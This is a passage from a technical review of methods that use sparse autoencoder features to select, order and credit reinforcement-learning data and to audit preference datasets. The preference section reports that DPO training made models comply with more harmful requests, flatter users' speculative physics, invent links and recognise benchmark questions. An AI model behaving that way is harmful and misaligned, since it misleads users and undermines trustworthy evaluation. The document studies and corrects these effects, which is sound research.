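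The variant without difficulty is also hard to interpret. If trainability replaces difficulty in the formula for $M$, then $\Sigma_d$ equals $\Sigma_r$ and $M$ becomes the identity matrix. "Trainability without difficulty" and "no whitening" should then choose the same problems, yet the two variants scored 63.8 and 57.8. Either they differ in a way Li and colleagues don't describe, or training the same model twice on the same subset can give results six points apart.

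The gradient coordinates matter more than their description as an optional extra suggests. Without them, the lead over LIMR shrinks from 3.9 to 1.1 points on Qwen3-4B and from 4.0 to 2.8 on Qwen3-1.7B. On Llama, selection using only features and verifier results scores slightly below random selection. Feature groups still seem to describe content usefully, since replacing them with compressed dense gradients lowered the Qwen3-4B score to 62.5.

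Li and colleagues don't say why Llama gained so little. It answered only about 22 per cent of the test problems correctly after training, so it probably failed all eight attempts on much of the pool. In that case, the verifier would give many problems the same two weights, and IRDS would have less information for choosing among them. *CircuitLens* (2026), which selects reinforcement learning problems by a different internal signal, also found that the benefit depends on the model. Its 7-billion-parameter model gained from unfamiliar problems, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rewards on those problems varied too little for it to benefit.

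### Weights that go out of date

IRDS computes its weights once, before training, and keeps the same subset as the model improves. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) confirms that problem difficulty changes during GRPO training and recommends estimating it from the current model.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts provides no signal as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. With eight rollouts, this chance is under 1 per cent for a problem the model solves half the time, but 43 per cent if training raises the success rate to 90 per cent. In the paper's simulation of 150 training steps on 6,000 problems, the share of groups without a signal rose throughout as the simulated model mastered more problems. The IRDS runs lasted about 126 steps (two passes through the subset in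 batches of 128), which is long enough for a similar rise.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest updating the weights during training while keeping the SAE fixed. The verifier weights would take the most compute to update because they depend on rollouts. On a machine with eight GPUs, selection for Qwen3-4B took seven hours, including about five and a half for the rollouts, 27 minutes for training the SAE and less than one minute for the greedy selection. That is a tenth of the compute LIMR needs, but still a lot compared with the 8.2 hours that Qwen3-4B then spent training on the subset. GRPO produces new rollouts for the selected problems anyway, so updating their weights would take almost no extra compute, but the model would have to attempt the other 80 per cent of the pool again.

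## Ordering, batching and weighting reinforcement learning data

A selector like IRDS determines which problems a model practises. Developers also choose the order of the problems, which ones share a batch, and how to divide credit among the tokens in a rollout. GRPO gives every token the same advantage. Two methods from 2026 use SAE features to make these choices. SAERL, which Jing and colleagues developed at Tsinghua University, selects problems and then arranges them in a fixed sequence of batches. SAEPO changes the advantages of individual tokens without changing the data.

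### Selecting problems by their gradients

Activations describe what a problem contains, while gradients describe what training on it would change. SAERL selects problems by their gradients, expressed in terms of SAE features. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B writes eight rollouts for each problem, and for every response token Jing and colleagues compute a gradient $\gamma$, a vector as long as the model's activations. The dot product of $\gamma$ with a feature's decoder direction measures how strongly the update pushes along that feature. For each token, they keep the 128 largest products, whether positive or negative, and set the others to zero. They average the results within each response and then across the eight responses:

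$$q_i = \operatorname{mean}_r\ \operatorname{mean}_t\ \text{TopK}\left(D\,\gamma_{irt}\right)$$

Here $\gamma_{irt}$ is the gradient at token $t$ of rollout $r$ for problem $i$, and the rows of $D$ are the decoder directions, scaled to length one. Finally, they keep the 256 features with the largest values across the dataset and take their absolute values, so each problem has 256 non-negative numbers.

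SAERL keeps a problem if its gradient is strong and doesn't closely resemble a stronger gradient from another problem. For example, suppose there are only two features, strength is the length of the vector, and a cosine similarity above 0.9 counts as a close resemblance.

| Problem | Gradient vector | Strength | Similarity to stronger problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5.0 | – | keep |
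| B | (3, 2) | 3.6 | 0.998 to A | drop |
| C | (0, 3) | 3.0 | 0.60 to A, 0.55 to B | keep |

B has a stronger gradient than C, but the filter drops B because A already changes the same features in nearly the same proportions. Ranking by gradient strength alone would choose A and B.

Dropping the signs can make the filter treat two examples as near-copies even when training on them would push the model in almost opposite directions. This would happen if the original values were (4, 3) for A and (−3, −2) for B.

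The hardest problems need separate treatment, because a problem that the small model fails in all eight attempts produces no reward-driven gradient to rank. SAERL adds these problems back. Earlier experiments showed that training only on such problems can harm a model, but SAERL mixes them with others, and some may become solvable as training proceeds. The final subset has 44,510 of the 103,022 problems in DeepMath-103K, or about 43 per cent.

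### Building an easy-to-hard sequence

SAERL arranges the problems using activations instead of gradients, and takes them from a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. Jing and colleagues run each problem and its reference solution through this model and apply an SAE to the activations. They keep 240 features and record the mean and maximum of each over the prompt and over the solution, giving 960 numbers. They add 26 simple measurements, such as length and the share of digits, and sort the problems into ten clusters.

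The clusters match DeepMath's topic labels poorly. One contains mostly short, easy algebra problems and another mostly integration problems with long solutions, so the clusters seem to reflect the form of a problem as well as its subject.

Jing and colleagues next train a linear model to predict difficulty from the same numbers, using 3,000 DeepMath problems with difficulty labels. Its predictions have a rank correlation of 0.749 with the labels on the rest of DeepMath, but only 0.135 on DeepScaleR, the dataset used for IRDS. Adding 800 labelled DeepScaleR problems to the training set raises the DeepScaleR correlation to 0.286. The predictor has therefore learned a good deal that is specific to DeepMath.

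Because the predictor may be consistently too high or too low within a cluster, SAERL corrects each prediction:

$$s_i = \kappa(\hat d_i) + \frac{n_c}{n_c + \tau}\,\Delta_c$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the raw prediction, $\kappa$ an adjustment fitted to all the labelled problems, $\Delta_c$ the average remaining error in cluster $c$, $n_c$ the number of labelled problems in that cluster, and $\tau$ a constant. If the predictions in a cluster are 0.6 too low on average, and both $n_c$ and $\tau$ are 50, SAERL adds 0.3. With few labelled problems it corrects less, since the estimated error is less reliable.

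SAERL then builds the sequence in four steps:

1. It sorts each cluster from easy to hard.
2. It cuts each sorted cluster into batches of 128 problems.
3. It alternates between clusters, so that every stage of training includes batches from different ones.
4. It exchanges the last eight problems of each batch with those of a nearby batch that has similar difficulty and length but comes mainly from another cluster.

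In the finished sequence, average difficulty rises from 3.92 in the first 32 batches to 8.22 in the last 32.

### What SAERL gained on DeepMath

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 900 steps and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The average was 49.5 with ordinary GRPO and 52.6 with SAERL. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose from 60.0 to 61.9 with a curriculum built using the small models, so the larger model didn't have to attempt every problem in the pool first.

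SAERL also learned faster, reaching a target score in 310 steps on average, compared with 537 for GRPO. The target on each benchmark is the lowest final score of any method in the comparison, so the step counts depend on which methods are included. In the ablation study, the same two methods needed 333 and 600 steps. On AIME 2024, GRPO first matched its own final score at step 40 of 900, so the count for that benchmark partly reflects one lucky evaluation.

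Training on 43 per cent of the data saves compute only if the developer also stops earlier. At 128 problems per step, 900 steps amount to about 2.6 passes through the subset or 1.1 passes through the full dataset, and both take the same number of rollouts.

The gain in accuracy also depends on how AIME is scored. Jing and colleagues count an AIME problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, but they score the other benchmarks by the average over eight attempts. AIME has 30 problems, so each additional problem solved adds more than half a point to the six-benchmark average. SAERL solved two more than GRPO, which accounts for 1.1 points of its 3.1-point lead. If AIME is also scored by the average, the lead is 2.2 points (49.0 against 46.8).

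The ablations on the smaller model show how much each step contributes:

| Version | Average accuracy | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all data | 49.5 | – |
| Batching by cluster, without ordering | 49.8 | 0.3 |
| Ordering by difficulty, without clusters | 50.9 | 1.4 |
| Selection alone | 52.4 | 2.9 |
| Curriculum alone (ordering and batching) | 52.5 | 3.0 |
| Full SAERL | 52.6 | 3.1 |

Selection and the curriculum each provide nearly the whole gain alone, and adding the other raises the score by 0.1 or 0.2 points. If their gains added up, the full method would score about 55.4. Both steps may fix the same inefficiency, such as time spent on problems that teach the model little at that stage. The difference between the curriculum alone and the full method is small partly because the curriculum alone solved one more AIME problem. On the other five benchmarks, the averages are 53.4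 for GRPO, 55.0 for the curriculum alone and 55.7 for full SAERL. Jing and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so even that 0.7-point difference is uncertain.

Within the curriculum, ordering alone gains 1.4 points and batching alone gains 0.3, but together they gain 3.0. For a developer with limited time, the table supports implementing either the selection or the complete curriculum, then testing whether the other adds anything.

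Sorting the problems by DeepMath's own difficulty labels scored 50.5, close to the 50.9 from sorting by SAERL's predictions, so the predictor mainly saves labelling. The improvement to 52.5 comes from combining the order with clusters. The source of the labels also matters. The curriculum scored 50.9 when the predictor was trained on 3,000 labelled DeepScaleR problems instead.

Jing and colleagues also tested SAERL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, like Olmo's, replaces groups with identical rewards. DAPO alone scored 51.6, and adding SAERL raised the score to 53.0. The smaller gain is consistent with both methods reducing the time spent on uninformative problems, though DAPO generates up to three times as many rollouts per step to do so.

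### Why the most diverse batches did worse

Jing and colleagues tested whether the assumption behind coverage methods, that more variety is better, also holds for batches. They exchanged 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32 problems out of 128 between batches and kept the rest of the curriculum the same. Performance improved up to eight and then fell, even though batches with 32 exchanged problems were the most diverse. Training with eight also reached a fixed accuracy threshold in the fewest steps.

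They explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A training step uses the average gradient of its batch to estimate the direction that would help on the data as a whole. Problems from one cluster tend to have similar gradients, so their average is stable, but it may suit only that cluster. Adding a few problems from another cluster can correct this bias, but adding too many can overcorrect it.

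Let $G$ be the desired gradient, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_d$ the average gradients of the two clusters, and $\rho$ the share of the batch taken from the second. If gradients vary equally within both clusters, mixing changes the expected squared error by

$$\Delta(\rho) = -2\rho\,\langle G - \mu_c,\ \mu_d - \mu_c\rangle + \rho^2\,\|\mu_d - \mu_c\|^2$$

The first term is the reduction in error from moving towards $G$, and the second is the error added by moving too far. In one dimension, suppose $G = 1$, $\mu_c = 0$ and $\mu_d = 4$. Then $\Delta(\rho) = -8\rho + 16\rho^2$. The error is smallest when a quarter of the batch comes from the second cluster. At one half, mixing has no benefit, and beyond that it increases the error.

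This shows that an optimal amount of mixing can exist, but not that it should be eight problems in 128. Jing and colleagues call the account heuristic and didn't measure whether problems close together in SAE space have similar gradients. The account also covers only two clusters. A batch drawn at random from the whole dataset has no cluster bias, so the account doesn't explain why it would do worse than a mostly uniform one.

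The ablations suggest that the benefit of mixing depends on the order of the problems. When problems were not sorted by difficulty, cluster batches scored 50.1 without exchange and 49.8 with it. Moderate mixing seems useful for refining an easy-to-hard curriculum, but there is no evidence that it improves batches in general.

### What SAERL needs besides features

SAERL still uses several external signals. The verifier marks rollouts when SAERL selects problems and throughout GRPO. The difficulty predictor needs its 3,000 labels, the default curriculum uses reference solutions, and the 26 simple measurements contribute to clustering and prediction. The reference solutions are optional, since features from the prompts alone also improved on GRPO, though by less.

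The selection step took 32.6 GPU-hours on the small model, compared with 61.7 for LearnAlign and 277.4 for CROPI, two other gradient-based methods. These figures exclude training the two SAEs, which took another 468 GPU-hours on a different type of GPU. Jing and colleagues treat that training as a one-time step and note that public SAEs for Qwen models have since appeared. Substituting an SAE from another model family, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the curriculum's score from 52.5 to 50.4.

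*Manifold Bandits* (2026) builds a reinforcement learning curriculum from ordinary hidden states rather than SAE features. According to the paper, SAE features could help to group tasks, but they would require extra choices about layer, dictionary size, sparsity and pooling, and the curriculum doesn't need interpretable features.

### Giving each token its own credit

SAERL fixes its sequence before training starts, and GRPO still assigns one advantage to a whole rollout. If a solution has nine correct steps and a wrong last step, training makes all ten less likely. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to distinguish between tokens in the same rollout.

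SAEPO compares each token with the other rollouts for the same problem. A frozen SAE encodes the model's activation at every response token. For token $t$ in rollout $g$, SAEPO computes the cosine similarity $c_u$ between its features and those of each token $u$ in another rollout $h$, and combines the similarities in a weighted average that favours the closest matches:

$$m_t^{(h)} = \sum_u w_u c_u, \qquad w_u = \frac{e^{c_u/\tau}}{\sum_{u'} e^{c_{u'}/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

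If the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.89, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average. Token positions don't matter, so SAEPO can match a calculation near the start of one solution with the same calculation near the end of another.

SAEPO then averages these values over the other correct rollouts, giving $s_t^+$, and over the other incorrect ones, giving $s_t^-$. The token's score is

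$$S_t = \rho\,(s_t^+ - s_t^-), \qquad \rho = \frac{2\min(n^+, n^-)}{n^+ + n^-}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts. The factor $\rho$ is 1 for an even split and shrinks when nearly all the rollouts have the same result. Finally, SAEPO standardises the scores over the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and adds them to the usual advantage:

$$A_t = A^{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\hat S_t, \qquad \alpha = 2$$

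For example, in the earlier group with two correct rollouts out of eight, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Here $\rho = 0.5$, and we assume the scores in the batch have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

| Token | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $S$ | $\hat S$ | Usual advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "radius", in a wrong rollout | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.58 | +1.42 |
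| "so", in a correct rollout | 0.62 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −1 | +1.73 | −0.27 |

Both advantages change sign, so training now makes "radius" more likely although the answer was wrong, and "so" less likely although the answer was right. Sign changes should be common, because with $\alpha = 2$ the feature term varies about twice as much as the outcome advantage. *CreditFilter* (2026), which weights tokens by the model's uncertainty and uses no SAE, avoids sign changes by multiplying the advantage by a non-negative number.

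SAEPO gets no signal from a problem whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, because it has nothing to contrast. If exactly one rollout is correct, it keeps its ordinary advantage because there is no other correct rollout to compare it with.

### When similarity is a guide to success

SAEPO has no labels for individual steps. It assumes that partial solutions with similar features have similar chances of success. Zhao and colleagues make this precise by calculating the expected score before the factor $\rho$ and standardisation. For a partial solution to a problem with success rate $p$, it is

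$$\frac{\bar k}{p(1-p)}\,(P_k - p)$$

where $\bar k$ is the average similarity to other rollouts and $P_k$ is the success rate of those rollouts, weighted by similarity. The score is positive when the most similar rollouts succeed more often than average. But the quantity that matters for training is the chance that this particular partial solution leads to a correct answer, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that $P_k$ approximates it. A sound step that no other rollout contains would match both groups weakly and might get little credit.

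Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption by editing single steps in rollouts. The language model Qwen3-32B introduced an error into 304 correct steps and fixed 120 incorrect ones, then checked the edits in a separate pass without being told which version was which. Introducing an error, such as changing 24 to 25 in $8 \times 3 = 24$, lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average, while fixing an error raised it by only 0.16. When the model continued from the edited steps, the errors cut its success rate from 74 to 17 per cent, and the fixes raised it from 15 to 32 per cent. The scores therefore move in the right direction, but they are a better signal of new errors than of repairs.

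The features with the highest scores on geometry problems respond to words such as "spherical" and "volume", and those with the lowest respond to words such as "if", "to" and "one". The low scores penalise "if" even in a correct proof. But a penalty that applied equally to every possible next token would cancel out on average, so only differences between the possible next tokens at the same point affect the update.

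### SAEPO's results

For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR with 64,000 rollouts per run, enough for 8,000 problems. They added SAEPO to GRPO and to GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates based on the probability of the whole response rather than that of each token. The competing methods also assign credit to tokens, using word statistics (KTAE), changes in likelihood (THR) or uncertainty (GTPO). The table gives unweighted averages over six mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

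| Model and algorithm | Maths: original | Best other token method | SAEPO | Code: original | Best other token method | SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 35.56 | 36.72 | 38.68 | 8.47 | 8.61 | 9.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSPO | 36.63 | 37.12 | 39.55 | 7.69 | 7.37 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 48.43 | 47.74 | 49.97 | 12.11 | 12.99 | 17.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSPO | 47.73 | 47.23 | 50.15 | 13.03 | 11.70 | 16.60 |
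| OLMo-3-7B, GRPO | 35.29 | 38.75 | 41.92 | 8.25 | 8.79 | 10.32 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSPO | 41.71 | 40.13 | 43.07 | 10.16 | 9.01 | 12.08 |

SAEPO has the best average in every row. The largest mathematics gain, 6.63 points on OLMo with GRPO, is over an unusually weak baseline, since GSPO alone scored 41.71 on the same model. The largest programming gain comes entirely from LeetCode, where Qwen3-4B solved 52 of 228 problems instead of 25, while its score on LiveCodeBench fell slightly. GTPO, another token method, lowered the mathematics score by 6 to 17 points in every setting, which suggests that it didn't suit this training setup and makes the comparison with other token methods less informative.

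The evidence that SAEPO's improvement is not due to chance is stronger than the equivalent evidence for SAERL. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-1.7B experiment with three random seeds, and SAEPO averaged 39.32, compared with 36.77 for THR and 36.03 for GRPO. The standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.6, and SAEPO scored highest with every seed. The replication covers only mathematics and one model.

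Further tests on the same model changed one part of SAEPO at a time:

| Version | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| GRPO without SAEPO | 35.56 |
| SAEPO | 38.68 |
| Score with its sign reversed | 25.48 |
| Hidden states instead of SAE features | 36.53 |
| Correct and incorrect rollouts standardised separately | 36.60 |
| No weighting for unbalanced groups | 36.90 |
| Comparing only tokens at the same position | 37.41 |

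Reversing the sign of the score lowers performance by 13 points compared with SAEPO, so the score's direction matters. Standardising all tokens together lets those in correct rollouts score higher on average, which partly repeats the verifier's judgement of the whole rollout. Standardising correct and incorrect rollouts separately removes that average difference and about two-thirds of the gain. SAEPO may therefore work partly by strengthening the ordinary reward, although separate standardisation may also remove useful information about tokens. Adding randomly shuffled scores, or increasing the outcome advantage, would help separate these effects.

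Other encoders also work, although the SAE did best when Zhao and colleagues trained three encoders of the same size on the model's own mathematics rollouts. The SAE version scored 40.12, a dense autoencoder 38.50 and a network trained to predict correctness 35.40. Most of the gain over GRPO was therefore available without sparsity.

The method is sensitive to its settings. Doubling $\alpha$ to 4 reduced the score to 35.77, almost the same as GRPO, and reading features from layer 15 instead of layer 21 gave 35.92. Zhao and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ and $\tau$ for all three models and both tasks, so the results on the larger models don't depend on tuning these settings for each model.

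SAEPO recalculates its scores from fresh rollouts, so they don't go out of date the way a precomputed difficulty ranking does. The frozen SAE could come to describe the model poorly as the model changes, but after mathematics training with GRPO, 94.3 per cent of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000. Encoding and comparing the tokens added 1.1 seconds to an 81-second training step. The full step with SAEPO took 92 seconds, mainly because models trained with it wrote longer responses.

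The method needs no difficulty labels or judgements of individual steps, but it relies on the verifier, which needs reference answers and unit tests, to divide every group into correct and incorrect rollouts. The mathematics reward also includes a 0.1 bonus for putting an answer in a box. The SAE redistributes credit within responses that the verifier has marked, and without those marks the method could not identify which features to reward.

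## Finding what a preference dataset would teach a model

A preference label records which of two responses a person or a judge model chose, but not why, whereas a verifier scores answers by a criterion that a developer has written down. If the preferred response is more accurate, but also longer, friendlier and full of bold type, training can reinforce any of these properties. SAE features can help a developer list the properties the model might learn before training starts, and then the developer can decide which ones it should learn.

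### Why one reward can hide several concepts

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result. If a model maximises a reward $r$ but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting distribution $\pi_0$, the best distribution it can reach is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward.

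Now suppose that the reward combines several concepts, and that $c_i$ is a score for how clearly a response expresses concept $i$. If the concepts are independent, their scores multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \log c_i(x,y)$$

Take two responses that are equally likely before training, with $\beta = 1$ and invented scores for two concepts.

| Response | Helpfulness | Bold type | Reward | Reward without bold type |
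|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.51 − 0.11 = −0.62 | −0.51 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.11 − 1.20 = −1.31 | −0.11 |

With the full reward, A becomes twice as likely as B, although B is more helpful. Subtracting the term for bold type makes B one and a half times as likely as A. A label that marks A as preferred shows only that A's total reward is higher, so a developer would see the same label if A were the more helpful response.

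*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for such concepts inside a reward model, sorting SAE features by whether they are more active on responses that people prefer. Of the features that are, one responds to calculation, programming and structured analysis, and another to ethical concerns such as privacy. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for such concepts in the dataset, before any preference training.

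### Testing which features the labels favour

Their main test case is Dolci, the open post-training data for Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT examples and trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model. A behaviour such as refusing a request usually involves several narrow features, so they sorted the features into 814 groups, putting together features that tend to be active on the same texts.

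For each preference pair, a feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1 per cent of the tokens. The score of a feature group $R$ on that pair is

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{g \in R} \big(\mathbb{1}[g \text{ present in chosen}] - \mathbb{1}[g \text{ present in rejected}]\big)$$

If a refusal group has four features, and the rejected response contains three of them while the chosen response contains only one of those three, then $u = (0 - 1 - 1 + 0)/4 = -0.5$, so the label on this pair counts against refusing.

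Next, Bhalla and colleagues sort the pairs into 512 topics, using the features that appear in either response and ignoring which response was chosen. Two pairs about graphic violence can therefore share a topic even if a refusal was chosen in one pair and rejected in the other. Sorting by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have guaranteed that every topic showed a preference.

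The test then compares the average score inside a topic with the average everywhere else:

$$\Delta = \bar u_{\text{inside}} - \bar u_{\text{outside}}$$

If the refusal group averages −0.30 on questions about weapons and −0.05 elsewhere, $\Delta$ is −0.25, so the labels discourage refusals more on that topic than in the rest of the data. The subtraction removes tendencies found across the whole dataset. For example, chosen responses may activate more features of every kind because they are longer.

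With 814 feature groups and 512 topics, there are about 417,000 combinations, so some will show large differences by chance. Bhalla and colleagues split the data into two halves and keep a combination only if $\Delta$ has the same sign in both. This check is lenient because a combination with no real effect would pass it half the time. They also rank the combinations by the smaller of the two differences, which does more to lower the rank of chance results.

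A second version of the test groups the features that occur in prompts, finds the preference pairs whose prompts express each group most strongly, and measures how the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs differ. This distinguishes a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice, which a count of all refusals might not.

The user explores the results in an interactive viewer, which lists the strongest combinations with example prompts. A language model writes a short description of each group. The user reads the examples and decides whether to keep the pattern, suppress it or amplify it. The statistics don't use the descriptions, so an inaccurate one could mislead the user but wouldn't change the ranking.

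### What the tests found in Dolci

To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci's 259,922 preference pairs with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The test that starts from responses predicted the changes in feature groups with an $R^2$ of 0.9, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation. The test that starts from prompts had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of its prompt groups cover only about 0.1 per cent of the data, so they have little opportunity to change the model.

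The high $R^2$ of 0.9 is limited evidence, because the forecast and the measurement used the same feature groups and the prompts came from Dolci itself. It shows that DPO moved the model towards the chosen responses on familiar prompts. Outside benchmarks are a better test of whether the predicted behaviours matter.

The most serious forecast passed that test. The response-based analysis found parts of Dolci in which the preferred response complies with an unsafe request. After DPO, the model complied with more harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks. In one example, the model refused and redirected the user before DPO, but largely complied afterwards, with disclaimers. Three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, also complied with more harmful requests after DPO. The largest was trained on the preference data for Tulu 3, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci. The models also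 refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, which suggests they became more willing to comply in general.

DPO also made the model use more bold type, tables, emojis, em dashes and horizontal rules. The prompt-based analysis found four narrower habits, all of which increased with training:

- accepting a user's speculative physics instead of correcting it
- writing fan fiction with questionable content
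- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links to answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented

On general sycophancy benchmarks, the model already scored high after SFT, and DPO changed its scores only slightly. Bhalla and colleagues also found few clearly sycophantic examples outside the physics group, so the physics result doesn't mean that Dolci makes a model sycophantic in general.

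### When reading the text would be enough

Much of this is visible in the text. Bhalla and colleagues measured tables and bold type with a string search, and a language model can recognise a refusal or a compliment. The difficulty is knowing what to search for, since few developers would think to check for flattery specifically in physics answers. The main experiments in *Anatomy of Post-Training* don't include a comparison with a language model that reads the same pairs, but two other studies make this kind of comparison.

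Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyse seven preference datasets without using the activations of the model to be trained. They convert each response into a text embedding, subtract one embedding in a pair from the other, and train a small SAE on the differences. It has only 32 features, about four of them active per pair. A language model describes each feature, and a regression estimates its effect on the label:

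$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the difference, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from looking important just because it appears in longer responses.

Movva and colleagues predicted preferences from the features alone with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766. A few dozen readable features therefore captured about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

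The features also revealed conflicts between datasets. In LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot responses, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, even though the refusals were often correct. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Mixing the two datasets would therefore train a model on contradictory preferences about refusing requests.

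Features can also show when preference labels could teach a model the wrong lesson. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. The examples suggest that these responses lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A model trained on the labels could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

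Language models can produce similar summaries directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference data into a short list of written principles. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, the SAE method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and the written principles missed the preference against refusals in LMArena. But Movva and colleagues also cite another method that prompts language models, and it did find that many LMArena votes conflict with safety. A language model could therefore find this information by reading the text, but whether it did depended on the procedure.

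*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compares datasets by running every text through Llama 3.3 70B and recording which SAE features are active. The features whose frequency differs most between datasets become hypotheses about how the datasets differ. On responses from different chatbots, this method found larger differences than a language model did when asked to describe the differences, and using the language model cost two to eight times as much.

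The features had a clearer advantage for unexpected combinations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the pairings, while a language model found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts. They also traced Tulu 3's use of the phrase "I hope it is correct" to its post-training data, where the phrase followed mathematics prompts with a particular format. An ordinary text search will find the phrase once someone suspects it.

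The two approaches also work well together. After finding their features, Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset, which let them compare the same preference across datasets with different SAEs.

### Four ways to keep a model from learning a concept

Once a developer has identified an unwanted concept, Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to deal with it:

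1. Data filtering removes the examples or tokens that carry the concept.
2. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.
3. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, and stops afterwards.
4. Reward shaping subtracts a concept score $s_u$ from the reward, giving $r' = r - \lambda s_u$. The score can come from an SAE feature or another detector, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction.

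The second and third look backwards, because they make the unwanted behaviour more likely during training. The idea is that the model has less reason to change its weights if something temporary already accounts for the behaviour. For DPO, Bhalla and colleagues express this by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta_\theta + \lambda \Delta A\big)$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ measures how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. $\Delta A$ measures how much the added prompt or steering favours the chosen response over the rejected one.

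At the start of training $\Delta_\theta = 0$, so in ordinary DPO the gradient from each pair is proportional to $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$. This factor falls to 0.12 if the chosen response shows the unwanted trait and $\lambda \Delta A = 2$, and rises to 0.88 if the rejected response shows it and $\lambda \Delta A = -2$. The model therefore learns mainly from pairs in which the trait can't explain the choice.

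Bhalla and colleagues tested the four methods by planting unwanted traits in Dolci. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding positions on contested questions, and working the word "goblin" into explanations. For about 5 per cent of the prompts, they rewrote the SFT responses to show a trait and created new preference pairs in which only the chosen response had it. They needed to rewrite the SFT responses because a behaviour that the model almost never produces is hard to strengthen with DPO. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version of the data.

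A small share of the data was enough to teach every trait. Goblins appeared in half of the responses to prompts from OLMES, a suite of general benchmarks. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping during DPO reduced the traits fairly consistently, but token filtering was less reliable.

This experiment tests the corrections but not the SAE, because Bhalla and colleagues knew which traits they had planted and detected each one with a single direction in the dense activations. They computed each direction from the average difference between responses with and without the trait.

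### What to filter

The simplest filter drops every pair that expresses the unwanted concept. This wastes data when the concept is common. In LMArena, the two responses differ in Markdown formatting in 45 per cent of pairs, and dropping those pairs would also discard whatever a model could learn from them about accuracy or relevance.

Token filtering is meant to remove only part of an example and keep the rest. In the experiment with planted traits, a detector scored each word, and the filter removed those that scored above a threshold. This suits a trait like mentioning goblins, since a model can learn very little about goblins from a response without the word "goblin". But if the filter removes "henceforth" from a formal response, the long sentences and stiff phrasing remain.

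The detectors were extremely accurate at identifying whether a whole response showed a trait, with F1 scores of at least 0.96 out of 1 for all five traits, so poor detection doesn't explain the difference. But they classified a response by comparing its highest-scoring token with a threshold, and the filter applied that same threshold to individual words. The following invented scores, for two 200-word responses, show why this can go wrong. The thresholds are those Bhalla and colleagues used.

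| Trait | Threshold | Words above it | Highest scores among the other words | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 2.45 | 4 | 0.3 | ordinary text |
| Formality | 2.93 | 4 | 2.5 | mostly formal text |

Both responses would count as showing the trait, and the filter would remove four words from each. A lower threshold would remove more of the formal wording but leave gaps throughout the response. For a trait like this, removing whole examples makes more sense. Bhalla and colleagues left that option out because removing every planted example would restore the original dataset, which developers with real data can't do.

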